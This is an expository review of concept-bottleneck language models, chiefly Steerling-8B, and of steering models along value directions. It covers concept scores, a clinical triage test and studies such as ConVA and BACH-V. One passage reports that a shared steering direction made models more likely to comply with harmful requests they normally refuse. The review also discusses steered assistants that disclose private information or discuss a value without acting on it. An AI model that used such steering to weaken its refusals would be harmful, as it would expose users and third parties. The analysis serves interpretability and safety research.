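Steerling-8B writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts out blank, and the model repeatedly fills in whichever token it is most confident about. At each position, the concept layer takes the final hidden state h and splits it into three vectors:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, is the sum of the named concepts' vectors, each multiplied by its concept score. The unknown part, û, is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual, ε, is h minus the other two parts. In the later versions of the model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at each position.

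The output layer is linear, so the logit of any token y splits in the same way, with W_y as the output layer's vector for that token:

logit of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. Here is an invented example, in which the assistant has written "She is away because she is" and the next token might be "ill":

| Part | Contribution to the logit of "ill" |
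|---|---|
| Named concept "illness": score 0.6, weight 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Named concept "consent": score 0.1, weight −3.0 | −0.3 |
| Other named concepts | 0.1 |
| Unnamed concepts | 5.2 |
| Residual | 0.8 |
| Total | 7.0 |

The weight is the product of the concept's vector and W_y. If someone raises the consent score to 1 and leaves the unnamed concepts and the residual unchanged, the logit falls by exactly 2.7. (Recomputing the residual would cancel the change, because the residual would absorb it.)

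Training combines the usual language-modelling loss with three others. One compares concept scores with the labels, one trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the true labels leave out of h, and one penalises linear dependence between the named and unnamed parts. The labels apply to whole passages, so the model combines its scores for the individual tokens, k_t, into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

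1 − (1 − k₁)·(1 − k₂)·…·(1 − k_n)

Token scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give a probability of 0.84, no matter which token has the 0.8. The loss therefore rewards the model for detecting consent somewhere in a passage, but not for locating it in the right words.

### Exact arithmetic and uncertain names

The breakdown of each logit is exact by definition, because the residual is whatever the concepts leave out. The sum would still be exact if a developer chose any other vectors for the concepts or shuffled all 33,732 concept names.

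In the example's consent row, raising the score made the assistant less likely to write "ill", even though the colleague's consent ought to make disclosure more likely. This could happen if the score measured whether a text discusses consent, since such texts are often about withholding information. The breakdown would still predict the fall of 2.7 correctly, but it wouldn't show that the score measured something other than whether the colleague had consented.

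Madsen and colleagues draw the same distinction. They treat leakage as a mismatch between a concept and its description, which can occur even if the model responds to changes in the concept exactly as predicted. Their example is a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. To limit leakage early in training, they often replace the predicted concepts with the true labels before the output layer, as independent training does. They gradually phase this out because true labels aren't available when the model is in use. By the end, the language-modelling loss can adjust the concept scores in whatever way helps predict the next token, as in joint training.

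Other evidence is needed to show that the names are right. Madsen and colleagues report a concept loss of 0.002, but this is weak evidence that Steerling-8B detects its concepts, because almost every concept is absent from almost every passage. Their labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage on held-out text. A model that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, regardless of the text would have a loss of about 0.0022.

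Their test of how each concept affects the output is more informative. For a sample of concepts, a language model rated how well the tokens that each concept promotes most matched its name. The finished model's concepts averaged 3.81 out of 5. The average was already 3.73 before the training stage that taught the model to respond to steering, which was the first stage to reward this match directly. The typical concept therefore promotes words related to its name. For a topic such as Mediterranean cooking, that is most of what a user would want, but a consent score that promotes the word "permission" could still be wrong about whether anyone gave permission.

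### How much passes through the concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of a prediction using absolute values:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

On held-out text, this share averaged 0.851 after the main training run, 0.876 after a second stage and 0.893 after the model learned to follow instructions. The residual's share therefore fell to about 11%.

These figures combine named and unnamed concepts. In the invented example, the named concepts contribute 1.0, the unnamed ones 5.2 and the residual 0.8, so the share is 0.89. The share would be the same if the named concepts contributed 5.2 and the unnamed ones 1.0. A share of 0.89 is therefore possible whether named concepts contribute most of the total or very little of it. The unnamed concepts are a side channel, just as the residual is.

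The residual also matters more than its size suggests. When the researchers left it out, the share rose to 1 by construction, but the model lost enough ability that they put it back.

To study the effect of scale, they trained models of about 10 million to 5 billion parameters, with and without a concept layer. As training compute increased, the concepts' share and the match between concept names and promoted words rose, while concept loss and the dependence between named and unnamed concepts fell. Larger models mainly reduced concept loss and this dependence, while more training text mainly improved the match with the names. In Steerling-8B, the concepts' share was 0.876 after the second stage, below the 0.915 predicted from the smaller models' results.

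The dependence between named and unnamed concepts fell from 1.907 to 1.546 in the second stage of training, then rose to 2.863 when the model learned to follow instructions. The scale has no natural upper limit, so it's hard to say how serious the rise is, but lower dependence is better for anyone who wants to change a named concept without the unnamed ones counteracting the change.

### The cost in capability

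A concept layer takes up a smaller share of a model's parameters as the model grows, because the concept library stays the same size. The layer made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues compared smaller models and found that the layer shifted the curve relating prediction loss to computing power by a small, fixed amount, so the penalty did not grow with scale. The largest of those training runs used about 1/250 of the computing power used to train Steerling-8B, so extending the result to that model is a long extrapolation. The extrapolation predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72.

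At full size, the available results compare Steerling-8B with other organisations' models. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B, 60.0% for LLaMA3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. After being trained to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, where the other three models scored 27.9%, 55.4% and 51.7%, in the same order. Those models were trained on different data and with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the scores don't show how much of the gap comes from the concept layer. Measuring that would require a second 8-billion-parameter model with the same training but no concept layer. All of these models are also small and dated by the standards of late 2026.

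### Training for steering

A user steers Steerling-8B by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states at several layers. Madsen and colleagues expected this to work well because the vector is already one of the model's parameters and does not have to be estimated.

After the main training run, they tested it on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores, which is low if either average is low.

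| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the main run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but produced much worse writing. For about a third of the concepts, the concept score stayed near zero however strongly the researchers steered. They concluded that the model had never been trained with added concept vectors and had not learned to respond to them.

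In the second stage, they therefore added short periods of training for steering. They used about 400 million tokens of text with labels showing which tokens expressed each concept. At those tokens, they added the concept's vector to the hidden states and trained the model with two extra losses:

respond: −log(concept score at that token)

express: −log(total probability of the words characteristic of the concept)

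The first loss trains the concept layer to register the added vector, and the second trains the output to use the concept's vocabulary. In a smaller trial, the researchers ran the second stage with and without this training. It raised the concept rating only from 1.21 to 1.24, but it raised quality from 0.99 to 1.14. Much of the stronger expression in the table may therefore come from the rest of the second stage. Even with that stronger expression, steering only about matched what a prompt had achieved on the earlier version.

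A model can pass this test by writing about the concept without acting on it. One steered towards privacy could explain privacy law at length, then reveal the colleague's illness, and still pass. Turning a concept down has the same limitation. Guide Labs' method pushes the hidden states away from the concept and lowers the logits of the words the concept promotes. Applied to "harm", this could produce an assistant that never mentions harm but is just as likely to cause it.

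### A clinical test of the concept scores

In March 2026, before the Guide Labs report appeared, *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing Steerling-8B's concept scores could correct its mistakes. The model read 400 patient messages and case descriptions and had to determine whether each contained a hazard that needed action. Doctors had judged that 144 of them did, with hazards such as allergic reactions, dangerous drug combinations and privacy problems.

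Initially, the model flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so its answers barely distinguished the two. It flagged six of the 21 hazards that concerned privacy.

For each case, Basu and colleagues chose the 20 concepts whose scores differed most between hazards the model had caught and hazards it had missed. They then overwrote those scores and had the model answer again. The main results come from the 132 hazards in cases that a doctor wrote for the study. The model had originally caught 47 of these and missed 85.

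| Change to the scores | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken | Hazards caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 | 39 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high but normal level | 19 | 24 | 42 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 | 44 |

Every change in the table made the model detect fewer hazards. The difference between changing hazard concepts and changing random ones was not statistically significant (p = 0.84). The main result of 17 fixed and 25 broken came from turning the hazard concepts off, which one would expect to make the model less likely to detect a hazard.

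If the model had answered all 132 cases again at random, flagging 36% of them, the same share as before, it would have corrected about 30 missed hazards and lost about 30 correct detections. The random concepts came close to this, with 26 corrected and 29 lost. Overwriting the scores therefore seems to have changed the answers roughly at random, without pushing them in any particular direction.

Basu and colleagues conclude that the model failed because the concepts contribute almost nothing to the output, since 99.92% of the concept scores were below 0.01. This explanation is weak, because the remaining 0.08% amounts to about 27 concepts per case, and the later version of Steerling-8B deliberately uses no more than 32 named concepts at a time. The scores of the selected concepts are more informative. They averaged 0.053 for the hazards that the model caught and 0.051 for those it missed,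 so they contained hardly any information about why the model succeeded or failed.

The test is good evidence that overwriting concept scores did not make this release a safer triage assistant. It is weaker evidence about whether the concepts mean what their names suggest, because the researchers chose them by statistics, not by name. Some of the 20 could have scored higher on the missed hazards, and setting all 20 to the same value would then move some in the wrong direction.

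It is also unclear whether the tested release had been trained for steering. Basu and colleagues give the software version as 0.1.2 and cite the release of the base model, but don't say which stages of training the model had been through. The training that Guide Labs later described might not have helped anyway, because it prepares the model for vectors added to its hidden states, whereas this test overwrote scores in the concept layer.

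The triage paper by Basu and colleagues describes the library as a curated atlas of 33,732 medical concepts, but Guide Labs gives the same number for a general library in which medicine accounts for 8%, or about 2,700 concepts. The triage paper's description is probably a mistake, and a reader who relied on it would expect the model to be much better prepared for clinical work than it was.

### Adding concepts to a pretrained model

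Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so other researchers add concepts to existing models. Akshay Kulkarni, Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues (2025) do this in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that most features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder were hard to interpret, ineffective for steering, or both, and that concepts a user wanted were often missing. Their concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder removes the least useful features and adds units trained on concepts the user names. They report improvements of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability. Their tests used models that interpret or generate images, so the results provide little evidence about values in text.

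Gated concept adapters, the design behind the missing-verb test, attach small networks to several layers of a pretrained language model. Each network turns the hidden states into a set of concept units, and a gate between 0 and 1 controls how much of each unit gets through. Training uses no concept labels, and language models name the units afterwards from the texts that activate them. The names are therefore guesses, as they are for sparse autoencoder features, but unlike those features, the units are the only input to the model's decision head.

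Ranjbar and colleagues trained such a model on a large set of online comments to detect toxicity and several related categories, including insults, threats and attacks on identity. Its F1 score for toxicity was 70.8 out of 100, close to the 71.6 of an ordinary network. They then switched off the units that contributed most to each correct detection, which lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.003 when they switched off the same number of random units.

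The triage test gave a strikingly different result, but the two tests measure different things. Ranjbar and colleagues removed the units that contributed most according to the model's own arithmetic, so the result was bound to fall whatever the units meant. On a task with 28 emotion labels, removing units had an even larger effect in a comparison model without the training that encourages distinct concepts (0.37 against 0.28). They therefore treat the effect as evidence that the decision relies on the units, not that the units have clear meanings.

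They also tried to make the toxicity model less sensitive to mentions of identity, such as a religion or ethnic group. They froze the model and learned a multiplier for each concept unit, plus a small correction to each label's logit. The average change in the toxicity logit from replacing one identity term with another fell from 0.45 to 0.24. The model also became better at ranking harmless comments that mention a group below toxic comments that don't, but worse at ranking toxic comments that mention a group above harmless comments that don't. Its F1 score fell from 70.8 to 69.8.

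This usefully corrects a value-laden decision without retraining the language model. The method set the multipliers automatically and never used the units' names, so it would have worked equally well if every name had been wrong.

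## Steering language models along value directions

Guide Labs could steer Steerling-8B with vectors already built into the model, one for each named concept. An ordinary language model has no built-in vectors for named concepts, so anyone who wants to steer it towards consent or fairness must first estimate a direction from its hidden states.

### Building a direction from contrasting answers

The most common method compares two sets of answers, one that respects the value and one that violates it. A researcher runs both sets through the model, records the hidden states at one layer, and averages them over the tokens of each answer and then over each set. The value direction is the difference between the two averages:

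d = average hidden state (respects the value) − average hidden state (violates it)

Steering then replaces the hidden state h at each token with h + α·d while the model writes.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for answers that respect consent and (1, 2) for answers that ignore it. The consent direction would be their difference, (2, −1). With α = 0.5, steering would change a hidden state of (1, 1) to (2, 0.5), which the later layers would then process.

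Researchers find a workable steering strength by trial and error, because steering too strongly ruins the model's writing. In *VIAS*, a study of workplace values, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) found that a strength of 12 cut one model's compliance with those values to 36.4%, and a strength of 96 cut another's to 0.4%.

The direction picks up anything that differs on average between the two sets, whether or not it relates to the value. For *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for sentences that promote security, one of Schwartz's ten values, and sentences that oppose it. Words such as "digital" and "financial" were common in the first set and rare in the second. Of the 25 most frequent words in each set, 22 were missing from the other set's list. A direction built from these sentences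 would partly represent the topic of online banking.

They then had GPT-4o rewrite each sentence that promotes security as one that opposes it, keeping the situation and grammar as similar as possible. This reduced the number of unshared words from 22 to 8, and the remaining ones included "safe" and "secure", which are relevant to the value.

Their method, ConVA, gets the direction from a probe. It fits σ(w·h + b) to predict which set a text came from, using 100 pairs per value, and takes v = w/‖w‖ as the value direction, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The probe also sets the strength. If its probability at some token is below a threshold P₀, ConVA adds just enough of v to reach the threshold:

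push = (logit of P₀ − w·h − b) / ‖w‖

For example, a threshold of 0.9 has a logit of 2.2. If the consent probe gives a logit of −1 at some token and ‖w‖ is 2, the push is 1.6. A token already above the threshold gets no push. The push guarantees that the probe's output will indicate consent, so only the model's answers can show whether its behaviour has changed.

### What steering leaves unconstrained

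Unlike a concept bottleneck, steering does not limit what a decision can depend on. Hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 dimensions, so steering along one direction leaves 3,583 perpendicular directions unchanged. A steered assistant can still base its answer on the manager's rank or tone, and it displays no scores that would reveal this. Steering along a value direction may change the decision, but the decision doesn't have to depend on that direction. Mittal and colleagues write that their method "shifts a distribution of behaviour rather than enforcing anything".

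A direction can steer a model without playing any part in its usual decisions. If adding a consent direction makes the assistant refuse more often, the later layers evidently respond to that direction. But the hidden state may hardly vary along it across ordinary requests, in which case the unsteered decisions depend on something else.

### Whether steering changes choices

Jin and colleagues tested ConVA on 100 questions for each of the ten values. One of the questions for achievement asks whether to attend industry events at the cost of missing family gatherings. An answer counts as a success if it gives priority to the target value. Three people rated 100 answers from each of three methods, all using Llama-2-7b-chat:

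| Method | Gives priority to the value | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to hold the value | 30–43% | 99–100% |
| Steering by a difference of averages | 47–52% | 85–86% |
| ConVA | 79–87% | 99–100% |

The ranges show the lowest and highest results from the three raters. ConVA worked about as well when the prompt told the model to play someone who rejects the value. It also beat the alternatives on most values in newer models, including one with 72 billion parameters.

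These effects are large, though the test may overstate them. Without steering, the model answered a question about traditional holidays with a list of pros and cons that prioritized nothing. In some of the successes, then, the model may have gone from giving no advice to giving one-sided advice, without reversing an earlier choice.

Steering also made the model worse at unrelated tasks. On four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, its score fell from 47.6% to 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. ConVA therefore uses a separate model as a gate, which allows steering only when a question seems to concern the value. With the gate, the score was 45.5%. Jin and colleagues treated all four subjects as unrelated to values, but one was business ethics, so a gate that passes this test might also leave some moral questions unsteered.

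*BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang et al., 2026) examined six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and ten values, including patriotism, equality, integrity and curiosity. GPT-4o rated how relevant each word in a set of short texts was to a value, and the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the ratings from the model's activations. They then steered the model along the probe's direction during three tasks: judging whether an abstract passage concerned the value, judging whether an ambiguous story did, and choosing between two actions.

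For the stories and the choices, the average probability of the answer that fitted the value started near 50% and rose or fell with the strength and sign of the steering. In one choice, a student is having dinner with a friend whose country is in conflict with the student's. Without steering, Llama 3 8B chose to discuss the conflict openly. With strong steering towards patriotism, it chose to change the subject and emphasise the positive aspects of the student's own nation.

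Steering did not change the model's average judgment of abstract passages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors in the model, but they also note that, before steering, it already judged nearly all these passages clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant. That may be enough to explain the result, because adding 1 to a logit raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises one of 99% only to 99.6%. The researchers had removed the stories and choices on which the unsteered model was nearly certain, so the effects there come from cases that steering could easily change.

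The story task also measures whether the model considers a value relevant, which is different from acting on it. When steered towards integrity, Qwen3-8B began to say that a critic's dishonest praise for a mediocre novel was related to integrity because the praise compromised it. The choice task is closer to a decision, but it records only the letter of the option the model picks. In a published example about accepting dessert after a large meal, Llama 3 8B picked the letter for one action and recommended the opposite action in its explanation at every steering strength shown, including zero.

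*BACH-V* and ConVA start from a named value and look for its direction. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from sparse autoencoder features with no value names. They took the 25 features most active on the words "your values" in the prompt, multiplied each in turn by 100, and asked Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT yes-or-no questions about 17 values. One feature changed Gemma's answer to "Should I continue until everything is perfect?" from yes to no, and its answer to "Should I hang around doing nothing?" from no to yes. Both changes lowered its achievement score.

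On average, one in five of the answers that changed moved the wrong way. In Gemma, the best features were better at raising values than telling the model to favour them, but worse at lowering values than telling the model to reject them. The pattern was reversed in Llama.

Steering requires access to hidden states, which outside researchers don't have for the leading closed models. These three studies therefore used models with public weights, all released in 2025 or earlier, and their results can't show how well value directions work in the closed models.

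### Values a model expresses unprompted and values it is told to express

A researcher can collect contrasting answers by telling the model to hold a value, or by sorting the answers it gives without that instruction. Han, Lim and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2026, first released in September 2025). They gave Qwen2.5-7B and other models 26,334 questions from real conversations, once with no instruction and once with a prompt such as "You value Stimulation". GPT-4o-mini marked which answers expressed the value. For each of Schwartz's ten values, the researchers then used a difference of averages to compute an unprompted direction, u, and a prompted direction, p.

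The two directions for a value overlapped. To see whether the prompted direction had any effect of its own, they removed the overlap:

p without overlap = p − (p·u / u·u)·u

If u is (2, 1) and p is (2, −1), then p·u is 3 and u·u is 5, so the remainder is (2, −1) − 0.6·(2, 1) = (0.8, −1.6), which is perpendicular to u. They did the same for the unprompted direction with the roles swapped, and steered Qwen2.5-7B with all four versions. The table shows how much its scores on a standard values questionnaire rose, averaged over the ten values and five languages:

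| Direction | Fixed answers, 6-point scale | Written answers, scored 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Han and colleagues conclude that prompted and unprompted value expression share some mechanisms, and that prompted expression has more mechanisms of its own. Their results with fixed answers support this: the prompted direction kept about three-quarters of its effect, and the unprompted direction kept about a quarter. With written answers, however, each kept about half.

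To find out what prompting adds, they then subtracted the unprompted direction from the prompted one for each value. The ten differences had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.48, whereas unrelated directions in a space this large would have a similarity close to 0. Much of what prompting adds is therefore the same for every value.

This common part appears to be a general readiness to follow instructions. Adding it made models more likely to obey prompts unrelated to values, such as a request to use a particular grammatical gender in a translation. It also made them more likely to comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. It hardly helped with strict formatting rules, which the models seemed unable to follow anyway.

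A developer who builds a consent direction from prompted answers may therefore get one that mixes consent with obedience. If the manager orders the workplace assistant to disclose the colleague's illness, steering along that direction could make the assistant more likely to comply.

Prompted directions also push the model to name the value. When Han and colleagues steered towards achievement, frequent words in the output included "achievement", "growth" and "goals" with the prompted direction, and "work" and "project" with the unprompted one. An assistant steered towards consent with a prompted direction might therefore talk about consent more without giving it more weight.

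### Whether each value has its own handle

In the disclosure example, a developer may want the assistant to give more weight to consent without withholding more information in other cases. This requires a direction that changes only one value.

Mittal and colleagues tested this on workplace scenarios, each tagged with several of 21 values such as confidentiality, integrity and innovation. They first built a direction for each value in the usual way, by contrasting an answer that followed all of a scenario's values with one that violated all of them. The 21 directions were nearly identical, with average cosine similarities of 0.94 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.91 in Mistral-7B and 0.94 in Phi-3.5-mini. The same pair of answers can be used for every value tagged in a scenario, so each direction mostly captured the general difference between complying and violating.

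This shared signal probably differs from the obedience that Han and colleagues found, because the answers that violated the values also followed an instruction to do so. It seems closer to a general contrast between good and bad conduct at work.

Reversing a compliance direction should make a model comply less. Strong steering in the reversed direction lowered Mistral's compliance from 87% to 63% but hardly changed Qwen's or Phi's. A direction can therefore separate good answers from bad ones in a model's hidden states but have little effect on its behavior.

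To isolate a target value, Mittal and colleagues wrote two prompts for the same scenario, one listing all its values and the other leaving out the target value. They kept a pair of answers only if the first complied with the target value, the second did not, and both complied with at least half of the other values. For each model, between 384 and 803 of about 2,965 candidate pairs passed.

The new directions overlapped much less. Ignoring signs, the average cosine was 0.09 in Qwen and 0.10 in Mistral, though still 0.45 in Phi. Another measure, the effective rank, estimates how many separate dimensions the directions occupy:

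effective rank = (number of directions)² / (sum of squared cosines over all ordered pairs, including each direction with itself)

For 21 directions whose pairwise cosines are all 0.94, this measure is 441/392, or about 1.1, so they behave almost like a single direction. It would be 21 if they were all perpendicular. The isolated directions reached 16.5 in Qwen, 16.1 in Mistral and 3.6 in Phi.

Less overlap did not make it possible to control each value separately. Mittal and colleagues steered towards one value at a time and divided the average change in compliance with that value by the average size of the changes in the others. A ratio above 1 would mean that compliance with the target value rose by more than compliance with the others changed. The ratios were −0.53 for Qwen, −0.14 for Mistral and 0.45 for Phi, so in two of the three models, steering towards a value lowered compliance with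 it on average.

Perpendicular directions can fail to give separate control over two values because control depends on how the rest of the model responds to each direction, which the cosine between them doesn't measure. Suppose the consent direction is (1, 0) and the privacy direction is (0, 1), but the later layers respond to consent along (1, 0.8) and to privacy along (0.8, 1). Pushing one unit along the consent direction then raises the response to consent by 1 and the response to privacy by 0.8. The small gains may also be partly a ceiling effect, if the models already complied with most of the target values before steering.

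Steering with the isolated directions did raise overall compliance. The main measure counts a scenario only if another language model judges that the answer upholds every tagged value:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, values not in the prompt | 60.8% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| Values in the prompt | 67.4% | 72.1% | 60.5% |
| Steering only | 62.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
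| Steering and values in the prompt | 69.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |

Prompting alone raised compliance more than steering alone in Qwen and Mistral. Combining the two gave the highest compliance in all three models, but the gain over prompting alone was statistically significant only in Phi. Measured compliance depends heavily on the judge. With a second judging model, unsteered compliance was 44% to 47%, though the same main differences were significant. Two human annotators agreed only modestly (kappa 0.25).

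For the steered rows, Mittal and colleagues averaged the retained pairs for all 21 values into one vector and used it in every scenario. When they instead combined only the directions for a scenario's own values, without listing the values in the prompt, compliance was 60.2%, 65.9% and 61.6% in the three models, close to the unsteered level in two of them.

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) steered advice towards the priorities of real people, which they measured with a questionnaire. For each question, their system multiplies each value's relevance by its importance to the person, then steers towards the two values with the highest products. They ran into another limit, because using more than two directions at once tended to dilute each one and made incoherent answers more likely. The disclosure example would already need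 three directions, for harm, privacy and consent. Self-enhancement values, which include power and achievement, were the hardest to steer, and ConVA also had less success with power.

If the handles can't be separated, a developer could at least try to predict the side effects. Kang and colleagues collected questionnaire scores from each model under 101 role settings, such as a female energy manager, combined with each of the 25 features. A standard algorithm then looked for statistical dependence between values and drew arrows between them. When a value changes, the values that follow from it on this graph should change as well, and the rest should stay the same. For comparison, GPT-4o drew a graph from Schwartz's theory. The table shows how often values changed in tests with new roles and questions:

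| Model and method | Expected to change: model's graph | Expected to change: theory graph | Expected to stay: model's graph | Expected to stay: theory graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompts | 69% | 51% | 56% | 60% |
| Gemma, features | 57% | 43% | 51% | 53% |
| Llama, role prompts | 57% | 45% | 47% | 50% |
| Llama, features | 74% | 49% | 46% | 55% |

The graphs built from the models' own answers predicted changes better than the theory did. But values that should have stayed the same changed about half the time, so a developer could not rely on the graph to rule out a side effect. It is also doubtful that the arrows are causal. The algorithm assumes that no outside factor influences two values at once, yet changing a role from nurse to soldier could plausibly shift several values together.

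Kang and colleagues consider features more precise than role prompts because each feature directly affected about four values on average, compared with 14.6 for role prompts in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama. The rates of unexpected change were much closer, at 51% versus 56% in Gemma and 46% versus 47% in Llama.

### Comparing value directions with a theory of human values

Schwartz's circle predicts which values should go together, so it offers a way to check a whole set of directions at once. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, used a version with 20 values, spaced 18° apart. For two values k steps apart, the theory predicts a similarity of

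cos(k · 18°)

which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 at five steps and −1 for opposites. They computed the actual similarities for all 190 pairs of directions and measured the rank correlation with the predictions.

They compared seven steering methods. Four start from differences between activations, including the difference of averages described earlier, while the other three adjust a vector until the model's outputs favour the target value. The gain is the rise, in percentage points, in how often the model picks an answer that expresses the value over a neutral one:

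| Method | Qwen3.5-9B: match with circle | Qwen3.5-9B: gain | Llama-3.1-8B: match with circle | Llama-3.1-8B: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| Rotation (SphericalSteer) | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| Gradual path (ODESteer) | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| Output-based: OPT | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
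| Output-based: BiPO | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| Output-based: COLD-Steer | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

In Qwen, two of the output-based methods didn't match the circle but still steered about as well as most of the others, so a direction can steer a value without fitting the theory. In Llama, the three methods that matched the circle best also steered far better than the rest.

These results come from models without instruction tuning. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, which is closer to what people use, the best match fell from 0.51 to 0.33. Within a model family, larger models matched better. With the difference of averages, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 in the one with 9 billion.

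Abootorabi and colleagues take a match with the circle as a sign that the directions capture what the values mean, and a poor match as a sign of shortcuts. This is plausible because a direction that picked up only accidental wording would be unlikely to place benevolence near universalism and far from power. The split between the two kinds of method held on a fresh sample of texts and under a complete paraphrase of the questions and answers. Methods that matched the circle also had more predictable side effects, raising compatible values and lowering opposed ones, but the match predicted these effects only somewhat better than the accuracy gain did.

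A match with the circle is still weak evidence that a direction is faithful. Even the best correlation, 0.51, accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the rankings. The comparison also leaves out whatever the directions have in common, because Abootorabi and colleagues subtract the average direction first. For example, the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), turns them into exact opposites, with a cosine of −1. Directions dominated by a shared signal, like the ones Mittal and colleagues found, could therefore match the circle very well even though steering with them would add mostly the shared signal.

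Human-sounding text is a plausible shared signal of this kind, because most of the answers that express a value came from human-written arguments, while a language model wrote the neutral ones. A direction towards such text could raise the accuracy gain for every value. The paraphrase test makes this unlikely to explain the match with the circle, but the researchers did not repeat the accuracy test on the paraphrased answers.

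The circle may also reflect how people write about values more than how the model decides. Texts about benevolence and universalism discuss similar subjects, so a model that learned only which topics go together could place the two values side by side. Jin and colleagues found that related values had similar directions in Llama-2, but so did some opposed ones, such as security and self-direction. In Kang and colleagues' tests, a graph based on Schwartz's theory predicted side effects less well than one built from the model's own answers.

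The test can't be used for values outside Schwartz's list, such as consent and privacy. To check a consent direction, a developer would need cases that differ only in whether the colleague agrees.

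## What components labelled as moral respond to

Suppose a researcher finds a part of a language model that changes its answer to a moral question. It is tempting to call that part moral, but the name may claim too much. The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" concerns a moral matter, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A component that shifts the model's next word from "wrong" to "justified" could be responding to any of these. Other prompts can separate the possibilities:

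| If the component responds to | "Mocking a child is morally" | "Interrupting a speaker is morally" | "Mocking a child is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral content | strong effect | weak effect | strong effect |
| Any judgment of conduct | strong effect | strong effect | strong effect |
| The word "morally" | strong effect | strong effect | weak effect |

All three rows predict a strong effect in the first column, so prompts of that kind alone can't show which row is correct. The same doubt applies to a supposed consent component, which in the disclosure example might respond to whether the colleague agreed, to misconduct of any kind, or to the word "consent" in the file.

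### Moral foundations compared with social norms

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, searched for the five concerns of Moral Foundations Theory in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each foundation they used about 200 one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play. They defined the foundation's direction as the difference between a model's average activations on these scenes and on about 200 scenes in which someone breaks a social convention. Both sets describe people breaking norms, so the subtraction should largely remove any general signal for misbehaviour, which neutral comparison scenes would leave in.

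They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled. In every base model, posts about a foundation scored higher along its direction than the social-norm baseline posts did, but the scores overlapped heavily. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate from the baseline. Given one authority post and one baseline post, a typical base model scored the authority post higher about 61% of the time, where chance would be 50%. For loyalty the figure was 56%. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the layer with the clearest separation on the same posts. Loyalty and authority were hard to tell from each other in all 14 models, and in one Llama model fairness was partly mixed up with the social norms.

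Steering had clearer effects. The researchers steered the models along each direction, by up to 20% of the hidden state's usual length, while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the score for that foundation rose and fell roughly in proportion to the steering.

This is good evidence that the directions influence answers, but weaker evidence that their labels are accurate. For each combination, Yu and colleagues searched all layers for the one with the strongest clean response and reported only the score for the matching foundation. A direction that made the model rate every moral concern as more important would also pass this test. A further test partly addresses this problem. Steering from authority towards care moved answers on a questionnaire about Schwartz's values in the predicted direction in 76% of 84 comparisons, after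 adjusting for any general tendency to give high ratings. The corresponding prediction about political views held in only four of the 14 models.

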